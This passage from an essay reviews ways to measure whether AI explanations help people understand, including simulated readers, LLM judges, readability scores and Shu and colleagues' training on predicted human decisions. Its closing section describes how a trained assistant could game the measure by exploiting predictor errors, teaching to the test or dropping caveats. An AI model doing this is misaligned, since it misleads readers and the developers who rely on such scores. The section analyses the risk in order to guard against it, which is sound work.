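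Training the simulation on real people's behaviour may work better than telling a model to act like a person. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulated student on one real learner's records, but leaves it to future experiments to test whether the simulated student and the learner respond alike to the same help from a tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a simulation valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. For instance, one that predicts exam scores could still be wrong about whether an anecdote distracts people.

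For now, simulated readers seem more useful for choosing which answers to test on people than for replacing those tests. Researchers could set aside some of the human results and check whether the simulated readers rank the three versions in the same order.

### Other shortcuts

A developer could ask a language model to find the sentences that a particular reader doesn't need. But a model that judges general quality may reward the extra detail. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, the judges' instructions listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to look for. The judges gave lower scores to compact explanations that had taught people in earlier studies, for lacking context and depth.

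A narrower question should help, such as what the reader could no longer work out without the sentence. But a judge that can already explain why salt melts ice might still overlook a missing step. Results from the three-version experiment could be used to test the judge, which should mark a sentence as removable if readers do at least as well without it.

Readability formulas take even less work to apply, but they can be misleading. The Flesch reading ease score rises when sentences and words are shorter. Adding the line about salaries to the core answer raises the score by roughly five points because the line is short and its words are simple. Adding the molecule count lowers the score by about the same amount because it is a single long sentence. A developer who relied on the formula would therefore keep the distracting salary line and delete the explanatory molecule count.

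Joshi and colleagues found another weakness in such formulas. GPT-4's explanations for the three educational levels had different average scores, but most scored in the same range, between high-school and college reading levels.

Messages in real conversations are easy to collect, but a user's silence is hard to interpret. Like simulated readers, these messages are therefore better for choosing what to test than for detecting harm to understanding.

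### Training on what people understood

Comprehension results could also replace people's preferences as the target of training. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried something close to this. Their participants had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post, with the help of hints such as "Look for em dashes". The method had four steps:

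1. *Collect decisions.* The researchers recorded 21,263 decisions by 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints from leading AI models. They were right only 51.3 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.
2. *Predict decisions.* A small model learned to predict what people would decide after reading a given post and its hints.
3. *Train on the predictions.* An open model, Qwen 3.6, wrote new hints, and training rewarded the ones that seemed most likely to lead people to the right decision.
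4. *Test on new people.* The researchers compared these hints with several alternatives in an experiment with 1,277 participants.

People with the new hints were right 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for people with no hints. The best alternative, which used the same method but had a language model make the 21,263 decisions instead of the volunteers, reached 55.2 per cent. That model had been right 76.4 per cent of the time with hints that hardly helped people, so its decisions were a poor guide to what people needed. The method also worked when people had to identify a US politician's party from a speech. They were right 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent with ordinary prompting.

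Shu and colleagues also trained a model on 18,891 human preferences between hints. People preferred the model's hints to the original ones 62.2 per cent of the time, but were right only 54.3 per cent of the time when using them. In the preference data, people chose the longer set of hints 58.7 per cent of the time when it was more than 50 words longer, but showed little preference when the difference was smaller. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on what people like can have different results from training on what helps them. It doesn't show that the preferred hints did harm, since people did no worse with them than with no hints.

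It also doesn't show that people understood AI writing any better. The new hints pointed towards AI for 81.4 per cent of the posts that AI had written, compared with less than 40 per cent for every alternative, so a participant could do well by treating the hints as the answer. A transfer test with new posts and no hints would show whether people had learned anything they could use on their own.

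The text readers prefer can also be the one they learn more from. Soós and colleagues trained a model to write science news, using only articles from which simulated readers had learned something. Human readers preferred its articles to those of a strong alternative system in 87 per cent of comparisons. They also learned slightly more from them, gaining 78 per cent of the marks they had missed on the first test, compared with 72 per cent for the alternative system's articles. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The two systems also differed in more than the choice of training articles, so that choice may not explain the improvement.

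For explanations like the one about salt, a developer could train a model to predict a reader's test results from the question, the answer and what the reader already knew. The developer would then train the assistant by rewarding answers predicted to help that reader pass.

### How an assistant could game the measure

Training an AI assistant to do well on predicted results tends to exploit mistakes in the predictions. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, the model of human decisions predicted that people would be right 71.2 per cent of the time with hints trained against its predictions, but they were right only 63.7 per cent of the time (before statistical adjustment). With hints from preference training, which hadn't been trained against its predictions, the model underestimated their accuracy by about three points. Developers would therefore have to keep testing new answers on new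 people and retraining the model that predicts their results.

An assistant could also learn to teach to the test. "Sugar melts ice too" can be a useful addition, but if the test has a question about sugar, a reader can copy the answer without following the explanation. Training would reward the sentence whether or not the reader understood. It could also reward an assistant for removing caveats that the test doesn't cover. Soós and colleagues warn that articles optimised for answering questions could lose nuance and scientific caution.

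Rewarding explanations only for readers' correct answers could also leave readers overconfident. An explanation that leads more people to the right answer might make the other readers more certain of a wrong answer, so developers should track readers' confidence and whether they detect errors, even if they train only on transfer.

The best protection against teaching to the test is to keep some questions and readers out of training. People who haven't seen the assistant's answers could write new transfer questions for each round, such as whether alcohol would melt ice. If scores rise on the questions used in training but not on the new ones, the assistant has learned to prepare readers for those questions without helping them understand more.
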